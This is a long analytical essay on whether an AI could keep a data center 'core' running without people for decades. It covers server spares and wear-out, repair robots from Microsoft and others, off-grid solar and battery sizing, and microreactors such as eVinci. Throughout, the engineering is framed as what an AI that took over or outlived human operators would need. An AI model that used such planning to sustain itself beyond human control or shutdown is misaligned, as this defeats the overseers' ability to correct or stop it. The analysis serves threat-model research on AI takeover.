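Natick's failure rate of 0.33 percent a year cannot hold for decades, because the average server would then last about 300 years. The project measured failures for only 25 months near the start of the servers' lives, and Microsoft planned to replace all the computers in such a vessel about every five years. A 20-year forecast based on this rate would underestimate failures as the servers age.

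New hardware often fails more at first, then less, then more again as it wears out. *SIGMA* shows the first part of this pattern in a cluster of newly introduced accelerators, which interrupted jobs frequently at the start of its run in March 2025. By August, the time between failures had grown substantially, partly because the operators had learned to manage the cluster. An AI could get past these early failures by running every spare for a few months before storing it, while people were still around to replace the bad ones.

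Wear-out is harder to avoid. Fans and pumps lose their bearings and seals, some capacitors slowly dry out, and repeated heating and cooling cracks solder. Pumps need an especially generous stock, because one pump can cool a whole row of servers. Engineers often describe wear-out with a Weibull curve, in which the fraction of units still working after T years is

exp(−(T/L)^k).

L sets the typical lifetime and k sets how sharply failures rise with age. When k is 1, the curve is the constant-rate formula. Suppose L is 12 years and k is 4, invented but reasonable values for a server. Wear-out would then cause less than one failure among 855 servers in Natick's 25 months, too few for anyone to notice. After ten years it would have stopped 38 percent of them, and after 20 years practically all. Keeping 1,000 servers running for 20 years would take roughly 1,400 spares, including those needed for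 random failures at Natick's rate, instead of the 67 in the table.

Spares can also go bad on the shelf. Rubber seals harden, grease separates, batteries lose their charge, and electrolytic capacitors, which smooth the current in power supplies, can break down when someone switches them on after years of storage. If a fraction g of the stored parts spoils each year, the starting stock has to grow from NfT to

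N × f × (exp(gT) − 1) / g.

At eight times Natick's failure rate, 1,000 servers need 533 spares over 20 years if no spares spoil in storage. They need about 920 if 5 percent of the stored spares spoil each year, and about 1,700 if 10 percent do. The actual spoilage rate differs from part to part.

Good storage would slow much of this. Cool, dry nitrogen protects parts on a shelf for the same reason it may have protected Natick's servers, and switching on each spare power supply every year or so keeps its capacitors in good condition. A robot is useful for this too, unless the builders have wired every spare in place.

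The AI's own files need the same care. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which leaks away when the power is off. The industry standard for business drives requires a worn drive to keep its data for only three months without power at 40 degrees Celsius. New drives stored in a cool place keep data much longer, but probably not for decades. A spare server stored for 20 years might start up with no model on it, and the AI would have to load a fresh copy from a machine that was still running.

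## Robots that repair data centers

Spare parts are useless to an AI unless something can install them. Project Natick had no way to repair servers underwater, so those that failed stayed broken until the vessel was raised. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) warns that such losses could add up over longer deployments. On land, technicians do most repairs by hand. A repairing core would need robots for this work, and several companies are developing them to save time and labor. Data Center Dynamics reports that Microsoft has had a team working on this since at least 2023, with the eventual aim of a "zero touch" data center.

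### Microsoft's plan for self-maintaining data centers

Hong, Sarantopoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Self-maintaining [networked] systems*, proposed data centers in which software would detect a fault, send a robot to fix it and check the result, all without a technician. They expected this to cut repair times from hours or days to minutes. The robots might also prevent some faults. A technician who reaches for one part often moves the cables around it, which can disturb other connections. This is partly why operators rarely service working equipment.

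The Microsoft Research team thought running a whole data center this way was many years off. It adapted the levels engineers use for self-driving cars to describe the path there. Level 0 is today's manual work, and four stages of automation follow.

| Level | What machines do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Every repair |
| 1 | Serve as tools, such as a device that cleans connectors | Operate the tools |
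| 2 | Carry out particular tasks | Supervise, or steer the robot from a distance |
| 3 | Carry out whole tasks from start to finish | Supervise a little |
| 4 | Carry out every repair | Nothing inside the server halls |

A repairing core needs Level 4. In 2024 the team was experimenting with robots between Levels 2 and 3, and found even the first two levels challenging. It expected the later levels to be easier once it had reached Level 2. That may be too optimistic for a core, because the last few repairs to be automated will be the rare and awkward ones, and a core has no technician to do them.

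The researchers started with the network, which has a huge number of links and accounts for a large share of hardware faults. Many of these links end in a transceiver, a small plug-in device that converts electrical signals into light for a fiber cable. When a link fails, the technician first reseats the transceiver by pulling it out, waiting a few seconds and pushing it back in. This restarts the device and can restore a corroded contact, and it works surprisingly often. If the link fails again, the technician cleans the transceiver and the end of the fiber, since a speck of dirt can block the light. If cleaning doesn't help, the technician replaces the transceiver, then the cable, and finally the network card or switch.

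Microsoft built prototype robots for the first two steps. One has a slim gripper that slides between the cables and grips a single transceiver. The other separates the transceiver from its cable, photographs the fiber ends, cleans any that are dirty and reconnects the two. The full sequence takes a few minutes. Inspecting eight fibers takes less than 30 seconds, which is faster than a trained person. If the parts still fail inspection after cleaning, the robot calls for human help. In a core, it would have to fit a spare transceiver instead, which the team thought its robots could eventually do.

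Replacing the fiber itself is much harder. Hong and colleagues' summary lists it among their robots' tasks, but they were not yet working on it, because it requires laying new cable in channels beside and above the racks.

They also rejected humanoid robots. Racks can be more than two meters tall, and even skilled technicians struggle to remove heavy equipment at head height or above. Fingers fit badly between tightly packed cables, so technicians who can't reach the transceiver sometimes pull on the cable instead. The team preferred many small robots that share as many parts as possible, each with a gripper made for its job. Such robots are cheaper and easier to repair, and an operator can add them gradually.

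Common parts would help a core even more, since a small stock of motors could then serve every robot. But a robot built to clean fiber can't also change a pump or wire up a solar panel. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do much of the work of automating the AI supply chain, because it includes too many different jobs to build a special machine for each. The best choice for a core depends on how many kinds of equipment it contains. Microsoft's approach would suit a few racks of identical servers, but a core that had to salvage whatever it found would need robots built more like humans.

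### How often the robots succeed

A single rack can contain hundreds of fiber cables that cross, overlap and hide the ports behind them. *Robust Optical Transceiver Manipulation in Cluttered Cable Environments* (Sarantopoulos, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a robot could reseat a transceiver in these conditions. Two cameras photographed the switch, and software built a three-dimensional model of the cables and of the tabs used to pull the transceivers out. A search program then looked for the shortest path to the right tab. The gripper could push cables aside along the way, but the path had to end with only the target's own cable above the gripper, so that the gripper would not close on another cable.

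In 1,000 simulated scenes, the gripper reached the correct position 92.6 percent of the time. Sarantopoulos and colleagues report that it succeeded in 25 of 30 trials (83.3 percent) on real equipment, where it also had to unplug the transceiver and plug it back in. With so few trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 65 to 94 percent. Most of the failures happened at the edges of the switch, where the cables are tied into thick bundles.

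These scenes were moderately crowded, with one row of cables and some free space between the cables. The system could handle only upright transceivers, and it had trouble with black tabs and cables in poor light. The researchers left denser cabling, which is common in real racks, for later work.

One of Microsoft's robots has since removed and replaced every connector on a switch for Nvidia's GB200 GPUs, according to *CRAFT*, a Microsoft page about the team's projects. The company calls the success rate high but gives no figure. For dense cabling, *Chopstick-Inspired Non-Prehensile Manipulation for Datacenter Automation*, by Khurana, Hogg and colleagues, presents a tool that slides between cables and opens a gap around the port. One arm holds the tool while another inserts the transceiver, and Microsoft reports that the two arms have completed the whole job on real equipment.

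A robot arm tested by the chipmaker Analog Devices was still far from reliable at cleaning a fiber connector. In *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, He, Laufer and colleagues (2026) trained the arm to unplug the connector, wipe it on a cleaning pad and plug it back in. The best version scored 76 percent over 48 trials, but that score averages the success rates for unplugging and plugging back in. The better versions unplugged the connector in 88 to 98 percent of trials, so the best one must have completed the whole job in only about 54 to 65 percent.

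The researchers had also made the task as easy as they could by leaving all the other ports empty. Even so, the robot failed when someone removed a red plastic block from the background, because the block had been there during training. The team got around this by cropping the camera images to show only the work area. Robots in a core would face such changes constantly, as dust settled, lights failed and equipment changed color with age.

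### Trials in working data centers

Meta is testing maintenance robots from Watney Robotics, Kinova and ABB. Their jobs include swapping network cables, restarting servers, reseating hardware and cutting power to equipment, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Tests Robot Technicians* (2026), which draws on reporting by WIRED. Techstrong IT reports that the trials are in Iowa and Ohio and that the robots still depend on human supervision. Their speed, their batteries and the complexity of the buildings also limit what they can do. This puts them at about Level 2 on Microsoft's scale.

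Robots already do some simpler jobs routinely. Tugger robots move heavy racks around Meta's buildings (Sheera, 2026, *Meta Tests Robots That Could Replace Human Workers at Data Centres*), and robot dogs that cost $300,000 each guard some of the largest data centers in the United States (Angelo, 2026, *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece*). Neither job involves handling connectors, so this experience is little evidence of how well robots could do repairs.

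Most of this work concerns servers and the network. A core would also need robots that could replace pumps, pipes and switchgear (the heavy switches and circuit breakers that distribute power). Technicians still do those jobs by hand. A pump is heavy and full of coolant, so a robot replacing one would have to close the pipes on both sides and reconnect them without a leak. A mistake in switchgear can destroy the robot along with the equipment. Pumps, pipes and switchgear fail less often than network links, but each failure can shut down many servers at once.

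### Equipment designed for robots

An operator can also make the robot's task easier by changing the equipment. The Japanese telecommunications company SoftBank (2025) announced a server rack without cables, designed so that robots could install and remove servers, replace faulty units and carry out inspections. Each server sits in an adapter. When a robot pushes the adapter into the rack, metal clips connect to a power bar, and the network and coolant connectors join automatically. SoftBank's *Inside Look* (2025) explains that a loosely mounted frame aligns the parts, so they connect properly even if the robot is slightly off. The robot finds the right slot with lasers and QR codes.

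With this rack, a robot only has to push a box along a guide instead of finding one port behind hundreds of cables. Factory robots have repeated this kind of movement reliably for decades. In December 2025, SoftBank was preparing to test the rack at a data center under construction in Tomakomai, in northern Japan. SoftBank's long-term goal is a data center that runs without human intervention.

Hong and colleagues asked for similar changes to network equipment. Large data centers use dozens of transceiver designs. Their electrical contacts follow a standard, but their handles differ in shape, color and stiffness, so a robot has to recognize and grip each one differently. In his debate with Cotra, Lee similarly thought that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most jobs if machines had bigger knobs.

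Somebody has to make these changes before the AI needs them. An AI that took over today's data centers would have to deal with their cables, which takes dexterity that robots still lack. If data center owners switch to racks like SoftBank's over the next decade to save on wages, the AI could manage with much simpler robots.

Replacing a whole module is easier for a robot than repairing it. *A Modular Dual-Arm Robotic Cell for Disassembly and Repair* (2026) describes a workstation where two robot arms take apart and repair industrial control electronics. One arm steadies the device while the other removes the screws. An old plastic housing can crack if the robot holds it too rigidly, and a large circuit board can bend or its connectors can break if the robot pulls it out unevenly. A robot that swaps the whole device avoids these risks and makes nearly the same movement every time.

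Replacing whole modules requires a larger stock of spares, because each swap discards good parts along with the bad one. Smaller modules waste fewer good parts but need more connectors, which can also fail.

*Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026) describes a design for a data center in orbit, where technicians could not easily visit. The design divides one megawatt of computing into 200 cartridges of five kilowatts each. A machine like the ones that fetch tapes in a data archive would swap them. Pumps and power converters come in modules of 50 to 150 kilograms, with pipe couplings that seal themselves when a robot disconnects them. Each module has standard grip points for a robot and a backup release in case the main latch jams.

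One megawatt could run nearly 70 copies of Kimi K3 on eight-GPU servers. Turyshev estimates that maintaining this much hardware would take about 400 robot operations a year, or 560 to 700 hours of work. More than 80 percent of these operations are planned replacements, mostly to keep the hardware up to date, and an AI with no supply of new chips would skip most of them. About 70 operations a year deal with failed or worn-out parts. If these take as long as the others, a robot would spend 100 to 120 hours a year on them, or roughly two hours a week.

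These numbers depend on failure rates that Turyshev chose as design targets, though the most important one, 24 cartridge failures a year, looks reasonable. At IBM's failure rates, eight-GPU servers using the same amount of power would have between 17 and 41 failures a year. A data center on the ground would also have different equipment around its computers. It would have no space radiators, but it would have a roof that can leak.

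The robots would still have to be very dependable. Turyshev wants no more than one operation in a thousand to need outside help after the robots have retried it, changed tools and called in another robot. Microsoft's robot failed about one attempt in six on real cables. If its attempts were independent, four tries per job would meet the target, since all four would fail less than once in a thousand jobs. But retrying helps less when the cause of the failure persists, such as when a thick bundle of cables hides a port. Equipment designed for robots should prevent many of these failures.

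### Who repairs the robots

Robots also wear out, and Lee thinks their durability and repair costs are a bigger obstacle than most people realize. A human body can work for decades in all kinds of places, while a robot prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days. Hong and colleagues similarly wanted to avoid simply turning today's data center technicians into robot technicians.

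Lee's example from the field is Starship, a company whose delivery robots are little more than boxes on wheels that travel at four miles an hour. When he saw them at a university six years before the debate, they worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but the robots are still not a common sight. Lee was not sure exactly why, but he suspected that making them reliable took a lot of engineering and that maintaining them took too much labor for a business with thin profits. In *CostNav* (2025), a study of what delivery robots cost to run, an operator says that every morning its employees clean the robots, do regular maintenance and make sure that each one passes its diagnostic tests.

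This argument is strongest for robots that have to compete with paid workers or run an entire economy. Lee granted that if an AI needed only a thousand or so humanoid bodies, it could get by with robots that broke down every week by continually repairing or replacing them.

Maintaining the robots in a small core might be easier still, because they would have so little to do. At 100 to 120 hours a year, keeping one megawatt of computers running for 20 years would take 2,000 to 2,400 hours of robot work. In Lee's example of the worn elbow, a motor fails after every week of use. At that rate, the core would need 12 to 14 motors in 20 years if a week means 168 hours of continuous work, or 50 to 60 if it means a 40-hour working week. Either supply would fit in a cupboard, although the AI would need some extra motors for each joint. Batteries, seals and grease would also age while the robots stood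 idle. Robots in a growing core, by contrast, would have to dig, haul and build around the clock.

Turyshev's design goes well beyond the minimum of two robots that can repair each other:

- Joints, cameras, controllers and grippers are standard modules that another robot can replace.
- Fixed arms stand close enough together for each to work on its neighbor.
- Mobile robots bring parts to the fixed arms, and the fixed arms repair the mobile robots.
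- Rails, winches and tow points allow the others to drag a dead robot out of the way.
- Each service area has a complete spare robot, or the modules to build one.

If all of this fails, a visiting spacecraft replaces all the robots, and people come only as a last resort. A core would have no visiting spacecraft or people to fall back on.

Turyshev calculates that if each of four robots works 95 percent of the time, at least two of them will be working 99.95 percent of the time. He calls this optimistic, because one software error or power failure could stop all four together. The calculation also assumes that something keeps repairing the robots. The space missions he reviews demonstrated abilities similar to some of those the design needs. For example, Dextre, a robot on the International Space Station, has replaced batteries and cameras while people on the ground controlled it. None of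 the missions showed a robot repairing a disabled maintenance robot.

The modules would make that repair easier. If an elbow joint comes out as one piece, with standard bolts and a single connector, replacing it is much like replacing a server in SoftBank's rack. The robots in Byrnes's story, built from old car parts, would have no such modules, so each repair would have to be worked out separately.

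Cotra thinks that poor control limits robots more than their hardware does, as it did with self-driving cars. She said in the debate that manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but that the robots aren't very useful. If AI became good enough to operate existing robots, many might already be available.

The cable experiments partly support her. To train their robot, He and colleagues had a person steer the same arm through each step about 100 times, which showed that the arm could physically do the job. Adding a second camera without changing the arm raised the score from 36 to 76 percent. But the hardware mattered too. He and colleagues left the neighboring ports empty partly because their two-fingered gripper was too clumsy for a crowded panel, and Sarantopoulos and colleagues concluded that they had to redesign theirs to reduce failed grasps.

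Cotra's reply addresses doubts about the robots' skill better than it addresses Lee's point about durability. Motors would wear out even under perfect control. But with that control, one robot could replace another's worn motor, so the robots could last until the core ran out of motors.

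## Running a data center on its own solar panels and batteries

Robots can maintain a data center only while it has power, and without people neither the grid nor diesel generators would supply it for long. Solar panels need no fuel and have no moving parts unless their mounts have motors. But they produce nothing at night and little under heavy cloud, so a site without a grid connection needs panel capacity far above its load and enough batteries to last until morning.

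### What the last few percent of reliability cost

In *How to Make Off Grid Data Centers Affordable* (2024), Austin Vernon, who writes about energy technology, sized the power supply of a hypothetical 100-megawatt data center in four sunny American cities. He took hourly weather data for a typical year and calculated how much electricity one megawatt of panels would produce each day. (A megawatt of panels produces one megawatt in full sun.) His panels turn on motorized mounts to follow the sun. The data center uses 2,400 megawatt-hours a day, so to get through the worst day of the year it needs

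megawatts of panels = 2,400 ÷ megawatt-hours that one megawatt of panels produces on the worst day.

Batteries were the most expensive component, so Vernon included only enough to run the site for 18 hours (1,800 megawatt-hours), which is just enough for the night. He then repeated the calculation with diesel generators making up the shortfall on the darkest days. The last column of the table shows the size of the smaller array divided by that of the larger one, which is the share of the load the smaller array could carry on the worst day.

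| City | Panels without generators (MW) | Panels with generators (MW) | Load the smaller array carries on the worst day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucson | 1,477 | 583 | 39% |
| Yuma | 1,773 | 526 | 30% |
| El Paso | 3,017 | 606 | 20% |
| San Antonio | 4,216 | 851 | 20% |

Without generators, the site needs 2.5 to 5 times as many panels, and most of the extra ones are useful only in a few weeks of bad weather. Even the larger arrays might fall short, because a core meant to last 20 years has to get through the worst winter in that period. Vernon used a single typical year of weather and expected worse results from a longer record.

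But fixing the size of the batteries overstates the need for the larger arrays. At Vernon's prices, the money for San Antonio's extra panels would buy about four more days of storage.

Vernon's estimate that the generators would typically supply 1 percent of the year's electricity is probably too low. His published script sets aside the 50 darkest days and adds up what the panels produce on those days instead of their shortfall. If he set aside 50 days for every city, and output rose steadily from the worst day to the fiftieth, the generators would supply about 4 to 6 percent.

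The correction undermines his suggestion to leave out the generators and slow the computers on bad days. Generators cost about $800 per kilowatt. If 1 percent more computers were enough to make up the lost work, they would cost about $400 per kilowatt. At 4 to 6 percent, they would cost $1,600 to $2,400, and a company would do better to keep its generators.

Other models give similar sizes. Ember's *Solar electricity every hour of every day is here* (2025) combines six megawatts of fixed panels with 17 megawatt-hours of batteries for each megawatt of steady load. This supplies 97 percent of the electricity needed in Las Vegas and 99 percent in Muscat, but only 62 percent in cloudier Birmingham. *Technoeconomic Analysis of Microgrids for AI Data Centers*, by Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, describes a design for 45,000 GPUs in eastern Colorado that runs 99 percent of the time. It has 399 megawatts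 of panels, nearly nine times the average load, and about 25 hours of storage.

Companies usually plan to cover the gap with fuel. *AI Data Centers Need Pioneers* (2025) proposes about 90 percent solar and 10 percent natural gas to keep battery costs reasonable, and calls off-grid AI unproven. *Google Launches 1-GW-Plus Co-Located Data Center* (Patel, 2026) reports that Google's new complex in the Texas Panhandle combines wind, solar and storage with gas.

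*Powering Hyperscale AI Data Centers with Off-grid Solar, Battery, and Hydrogen* instead proposes storing hydrogen in underground salt caverns. For a one-gigawatt data center, this would save $1.1 billion a year compared with using batteries alone. A core could also store energy this way without outside fuel, but it would have to maintain the machines that make the hydrogen and turn it back into electricity.

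### A solar-powered data center in Nevada

The closest real example is a small data center in Sparks, Nevada, that runs on solar panels and used car batteries. Redwood Materials, a battery recycler, and Crusoe, which builds AI data centers, opened it in June 2025. Crusoe (2025) gives the site's capacity as 12 megawatts and 63 megawatt-hours. Data Center Frontier's *Redwood and Crusoe Power AI with Circular Energy* describes the 12 megawatts as solar generation.

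The panels cover 20 acres and the batteries about ten more, according to Latitude Media's *Crusoe and Redwood Materials are powering a data center*. *Battery Recycler Redwood Materials Has A New Business* (2025), which reprints part of a Fast Company article, reports more than 800 battery packs, so each stores a little under 80 kilowatt-hours. The companies built the power system in just under four months, according to Redwood Materials' *Redwood and Crusoe expand compute to 7x scale*.

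Over its first seven months, the power system was available 99.2 percent of the time, according to Crusoe (2026), and unavailable for about 41 hours. With the public grid as a backup, Crusoe's cloud service was available 99.9 percent of the time, which would mean about five hours of downtime. The Fast Company article had described the site as fully off the grid, with no external backup. Either the companies connected it to the grid later or that description was wrong.

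Reports disagree on how much power the computers drew, which affects how demanding this test was. Latitude Media described a one-megawatt site with two container-sized units. Crusoe counts four units. After an expansion, 24 units will draw 20 megawatts, so the current four would draw about 3.3 megawatts if they are the same kind. Tom's Hardware's *2,000 GPU data center launches powered exclusively by reusable batteries* estimates four megawatts.

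The lowest figure fits best with how little sun the site gets in winter. Fierce Network's *Data centers eye solar for energy independence* names the solar supplier as Erthos, which lays its panels flat on the ground. Flat panels near Reno collect the equivalent of perhaps two and a half hours of full sun on an average December day. Twelve megawatts of them would produce about 30 megawatt-hours a day, enough to run 1.25 megawatts around the clock. Computers drawing 3.3 megawatts would have drained full batteries in less than two days. So in December the site either drew much less than that or relied heavily on the grid.

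The expansion will make the site a poorer model for a core, because most of the electricity would have to come from somewhere else. Fast Company Middle East's *Fast, modular, and solar-powered* reports that Redwood deliberately built more solar power than it needed and probably won't have to add any for the 20 new units. But 20 megawatts of computers running all day would use 480 megawatt-hours, and the panels would produce 72 even with six hours of full sun. The batteries could carry the full load for only about three hours.

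### Sizing a one-megawatt core

A one-megawatt load uses 24 megawatt-hours a day. If a winter day brings the equivalent of four hours of full sun, the load needs 24 ÷ 4 = 6 megawatts of panels, before accounting for losses.

Newkirk and colleagues allow 14 percent for dirt, shade, wiring and similar losses, and assume that batteries return 90 percent of the energy put into them. Suppose the panels run the computers directly for eight hours and the batteries do so for the other 16. The panels then have to supply 8 + 16 ÷ 0.9 = 25.8 megawatt-hours, and the array grows to

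25.8 ÷ (4 × 0.86) = 7.5 megawatts.

That is about 18,750 panels of 400 watts each. At a typical 21 kilograms each, the panels would weigh about 400 tons, and steel mounts would add a few hundred more. Newkirk and colleagues allow 4.17 acres per megawatt, so the array would cover 31 acres, a square about 350 meters on a side. Panels packed as tightly as those in Nevada would need less than half that area.

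Vernon's 18 hours of storage comes to 18 megawatt-hours. Newkirk and colleagues use a container that stores 3.9 megawatt-hours and weighs 38 tons. The core would need five of them, weighing 190 tons in total. About 230 used car packs like those in Nevada would store the same amount of energy.

Cloudy days require much more battery capacity. If an overcast day yields a quarter of the usual winter output, the batteries have to supply an extra 17.5 megawatt-hours. Three such days in a row would raise the total to about 70 megawatt-hours, or 18 containers weighing nearly 700 tons. The solar array would also have to be larger, because 7.5 megawatts of panels produce no surplus on an ordinary winter day to recharge the batteries.

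With ordinary cooling, one megawatt could power about 47 eight-GPU servers, each able to run a copy of Kimi K3. Together, these servers weigh about eight tons. The power supply weighs more than 70 times as much, even without the mounts or the storage for cloudy days.

A single server with its cooling, as in Byrnes's seed, would need about 390 solar panels, five used electric-car battery packs and two-thirds of an acre of land. The robot could take the panels from the roofs of about 20 houses.

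More efficient cooling would help a lot, because each kilowatt saved on cooling saves 7.5 kilowatts of panels. Vernon recommends submerging the servers in a fluid that doesn't conduct electricity and using water pipes to carry off the heat. This removes the need for server fans, and the cooling equipment uses only a few percent as much power as the servers. If the total overhead fell to 10 percent, the same megawatt could run 62 servers instead of 47.

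### Slowing down when power is short

A commercial data center sells service around the clock, so it spends heavily on the last few percent of reliability. An AI running without people would have no customers, so it could work less on days with little sun.

By Vernon's figures, a one-megawatt core in Yuma would need 17.7 megawatts of panels to run at full power on the worst day of a typical year. If it could cut its power to 300 kilowatts on that day, and cut it less on other dark days, 5.3 megawatts of panels would be enough, with no generators. It would lose roughly 5 percent of its computing over the year.

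The batteries hold 18 megawatt-hours, enough to run the whole core for 18 hours. One server and its cooling draw about 21 kilowatts, so the same batteries could run them for more than 850 hours. The AI could therefore keep running for five weeks without any sun, although it would think and act far more slowly.

Shutting down most of the computers every night would save even more. If the core ran only two servers and the controls after dark, using 50 kilowatts, it would need 0.9 megawatt-hours of storage (a quarter of one container) instead of 18. With 1.5 megawatts of panels instead of 7.5, it could do about a fifth of its normal computing on a winter day.

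Computing only in daylight would save on batteries, but a given amount of work would take nearly as many panels as it does around the clock. To do all its normal work in daylight, the core would need about seven megawatts of panels and four or five times as many servers. A company would spend far more on the extra servers than it saved on batteries. At Vernon's prices, 18 hours of batteries cost $6,300 per kilowatt, while a data center with its servers costs about $40,000 per kilowatt. But daylight computing could suit an AI in an abandoned data center with far more chips than it could power.

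Daily shutdowns would also wear out the servers' solder, which would heat up and cool down 7,300 times in 20 years. Where the batteries allow it, the AI would do better to slow all its servers than to switch most of them off. A GPU limited to half its usual power typically does well over half its usual work.

### What wears out, and what needs hands

The table shows the estimated number of repairs the one-megawatt core's power and cooling equipment would need each year. The design uses inverters to convert the panels' direct current into the alternating current that most data centers use. The figure for panel life comes from Newkirk and colleagues. The failure rates and the number of pumps and fans are round planning figures, and real sites vary widely.

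| Part | Number | Working life | Failing each year | Repairs a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 18,750 | 25 years or more | 0.05% | 9 |
| Inverters (500 kW) | 15 | 10 to 15 years | 10% | 1 to 2 |
| Battery packs (80 kWh) | 230 | 13 to 20 years | 1% | 2 |
| Pumps and fans | 24 | about 5 years for seals and bearings | 20% | 5 |

The total is about 18 repairs a year, compared with about 70 for a megawatt of computers in Turyshev's orbital design. But many of these parts are heavy. A car's battery pack weighs several hundred kilograms, and a 500-kilowatt inverter typically weighs more than a ton. The robots would need a crane or forklift, or units small enough to carry.

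Solar panels can wait longest for repair. Newkirk and colleagues assume that a panel loses 1 percent of its output in the first year and 0.55 percent each year after that, so it still produces about 86 percent of its original output after 25 years. The spares formula used for Natick's servers gives about 190 replacement panels over 20 years, only 1 percent of the array.

An enduring core could even do without panel repairs. Installers often wire about 28 panels in a row, and in the worst case one dead panel stops the whole row. After 20 years, about three-quarters of the rows would still work, at 89 percent of their original output. The core could make up for the lost output by starting with 50 percent more panels. Hail is a greater danger, because one storm can break thousands of panels at once.

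Cleaning the panels is the most frequent job. If dust cut output by 0.3 percent a day, the array would lose about a quarter of its power in three months without rain. Many desert solar farms already use machines to brush panels clean, but the machines' brushes, wheels and batteries wear out. In wetter places, rain does much of the cleaning, but robots would have to cut back plants that shaded the panels. A core would also be better off with fixed mounts, as in Ember's model, because motorized ones add thousands of joints and many small motors.

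The core could avoid inverters. Panels, batteries and computer chips all use direct current, yet Vernon notes that the worst data centers convert between direct and alternating current five or six times. He proposes sending direct current at 1,500 volts straight to the computers and dividing a 100-megawatt site into ten blocks. Each block would have its own panels and more than 30 battery packs, so one failed pack could not shut down the block.

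Some equipment would still have to change the voltage, but Latitude Media reports that the converters linking Redwood's packs last 15 years or more. The main drawback of direct current is that its electric arcs are harder to stop, so a loose connector could start a fire with nobody there to put it out.

Pumps and fans need the quickest attention, because servers overheat within minutes if coolant stops flowing. Each cooling loop should have a second pump already connected, so that a robot has days to replace the first if it fails.

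The batteries would probably wear out before the panels. Newkirk and colleagues replace all the batteries in their designs after 13 years, though by then the cells in the more reliable designs have lost only about 11 percent of their capacity on average. pv magazine USA's *Analysis finds “anytime electricity” from solar available as battery costs plummet* (2025) reports a design life of 20 years for the same type of cell. A core could keep its batteries longer, since the packs in Nevada had already been used in cars, and a pack with half its original capacity can still store solar power. Redwood monitors its packs and replaces those that degrade too far, which a robot would have to do in a core.

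A spare set of batteries would age more slowly in storage than in use. About half the capacity loss in Newkirk and colleagues' model comes from time alone, so a stored set might lose 5 or 6 percent in 13 years if something recharged it now and then. Heat matters more, because the cells degrade roughly twice as fast for every 10 degrees Celsius of warming. A broken cooling fan could therefore shorten a battery's life by years.

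If nearly all the batteries failed, the core could still run by day. It would need a few working battery cells to power it when clouds passed, and it would have to restart most of its servers every morning.

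## Small nuclear reactors that need few or no operators

A nuclear reactor runs day and night in any weather, so an AI's infrastructure that had one would not need solar panels or batteries to last the night. Ordinary nuclear plants are too large for this, and each one employs hundreds of people. Several companies are developing microreactors, which produce up to about 20 megawatts of electricity, and some want to run them for years without refueling and with very few people on site. One of the best documented designs is eVinci, from the American company Westinghouse.

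### How eVinci works

The eVinci reactor would produce 15 megawatts of heat, enough to generate about five megawatts of electricity. These figures come from *Safety Evaluation of Topical Report "Nuclear Design Methodology Topical Report"*, a January 2026 document from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

The fuel consists of uranium grains the size of poppy seeds, each coated in several layers of carbon and ceramic that hold in radioactive material. In eVinci's fuel, 19.75 percent of the uranium is uranium-235, the form that splits easily (Westinghouse, 2023), compared with 3 to 5 percent in an ordinary plant. This richer fuel, called HALEU (high-assay low-enriched uranium), allows a small reactor to run for about eight years.

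The reactor makes electricity in four steps.

1. Uranium atoms split, releasing heat and neutrons. Graphite blocks around the fuel slow the neutrons down, which makes them more likely to split other atoms.
2. Rotating drums around the graphite control the reaction. One side of each drum absorbs neutrons, so turning that side toward the fuel slows the reaction. Separate rods can stop it completely.
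3. Sealed pipes carry the heat away. Sodium boils at the hot end of each pipe, flows to the cooler end as vapor and condenses there. The liquid then creeps back along the pipe, much as water soaks through a paper towel.
4. The pipes heat air that a compressor has drawn in from outside. The hot air drives a turbine, which turns the generator and the compressor.

The sodium pipes are 24 feet long and replace the pumps, valves and seals of a normal cooling system, according to Nuclear Engineering International. eVinci has other features that reduce the need for operators. The reaction should slow by itself if the fuel gets too hot, and the heat that the fuel still produces after a shutdown can escape through the graphite, the reactor vessel and the shielding without a pump.

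According to the NRC, Westinghouse plans to monitor the reactor remotely and keep a limited staff on site for operations, maintenance and security. Westinghouse calls autonomous operation a "future goal". When the fuel runs out, a truck, train or barge would bring a whole new reactor, and the old one would cool on site before someone took it away.

### What would still need repairs

Westinghouse's *Electricity when and where you need it* compares eVinci to a battery because it has no pumps and no moving parts except the control drums. This is true only of the reactor itself, since the compressor, turbine and generator spin all the time.

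Small gas turbines typically need a major overhaul every 25,000 to 50,000 hours. Eight years is about 70,000 hours, so eVinci's turbine might need one or two overhauls before the fuel ran out. It might need fewer, because clean hot air wears the blades less than burning fuel does. But the compressor draws in outside air, so something would have to change the dust filters regularly. In a core, robots with a crane could replace the turbine as a single module and rebuild the old one later.

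The motors that turn the drums, the sensors and the control electronics can also fail. Some sensors must be close to the fuel, where heat and radiation wear them out. Radiation also damages the electronics in robots, so repairs near the reactor would be harder for them than repairs to the turbine. Westinghouse slides published by the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, list an inspection and testing program among the company's submissions to the NRC, so the company evidently expects to check the equipment during its life. Restarting the compressor after a shutdown would also require a battery.

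The run ends when too little uranium-235 remains to keep the reaction going, even with the drums turned as far as they go. It could end earlier if too many sodium pipes leaked. Neighboring pipes might carry the heat for a few failed ones, but a robot could not easily open a radioactive, sealed vessel to replace them.

### Where the reactors stand in late 2026

Westinghouse has tested eVinci's physics but has not yet built the full reactor. On September 3, 2026, a test assembly in Nevada reached criticality (a self-sustaining chain reaction) at 663 degrees Celsius. The Department of Energy's *Westinghouse eVinci Microreactor Achieves Criticality Milestone* (2026) says the results will help Westinghouse design a prototype. In August, the US Army chose eVinci for the next phase of Janus, its program to power bases with microreactors.

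President Trump asked for three new reactors to reach criticality by July 4, 2026, and four did, according to World Nuclear News' *Criticality for fourth US microreactor to meet 4 July deadline* (2026). Antares' Mark-0 was first, in June, followed by Valar Atomics' Ward 250, Deployable Energy's Unity and Aalo's Critical Test Reactor. A photograph in World Nuclear News' *Valar Atomics achieves criticality in DOE Reactor Pilot Program* (2026) shows that Ward 250 traveled to Utah by aircraft, so at least some of these reactors are easy to move.

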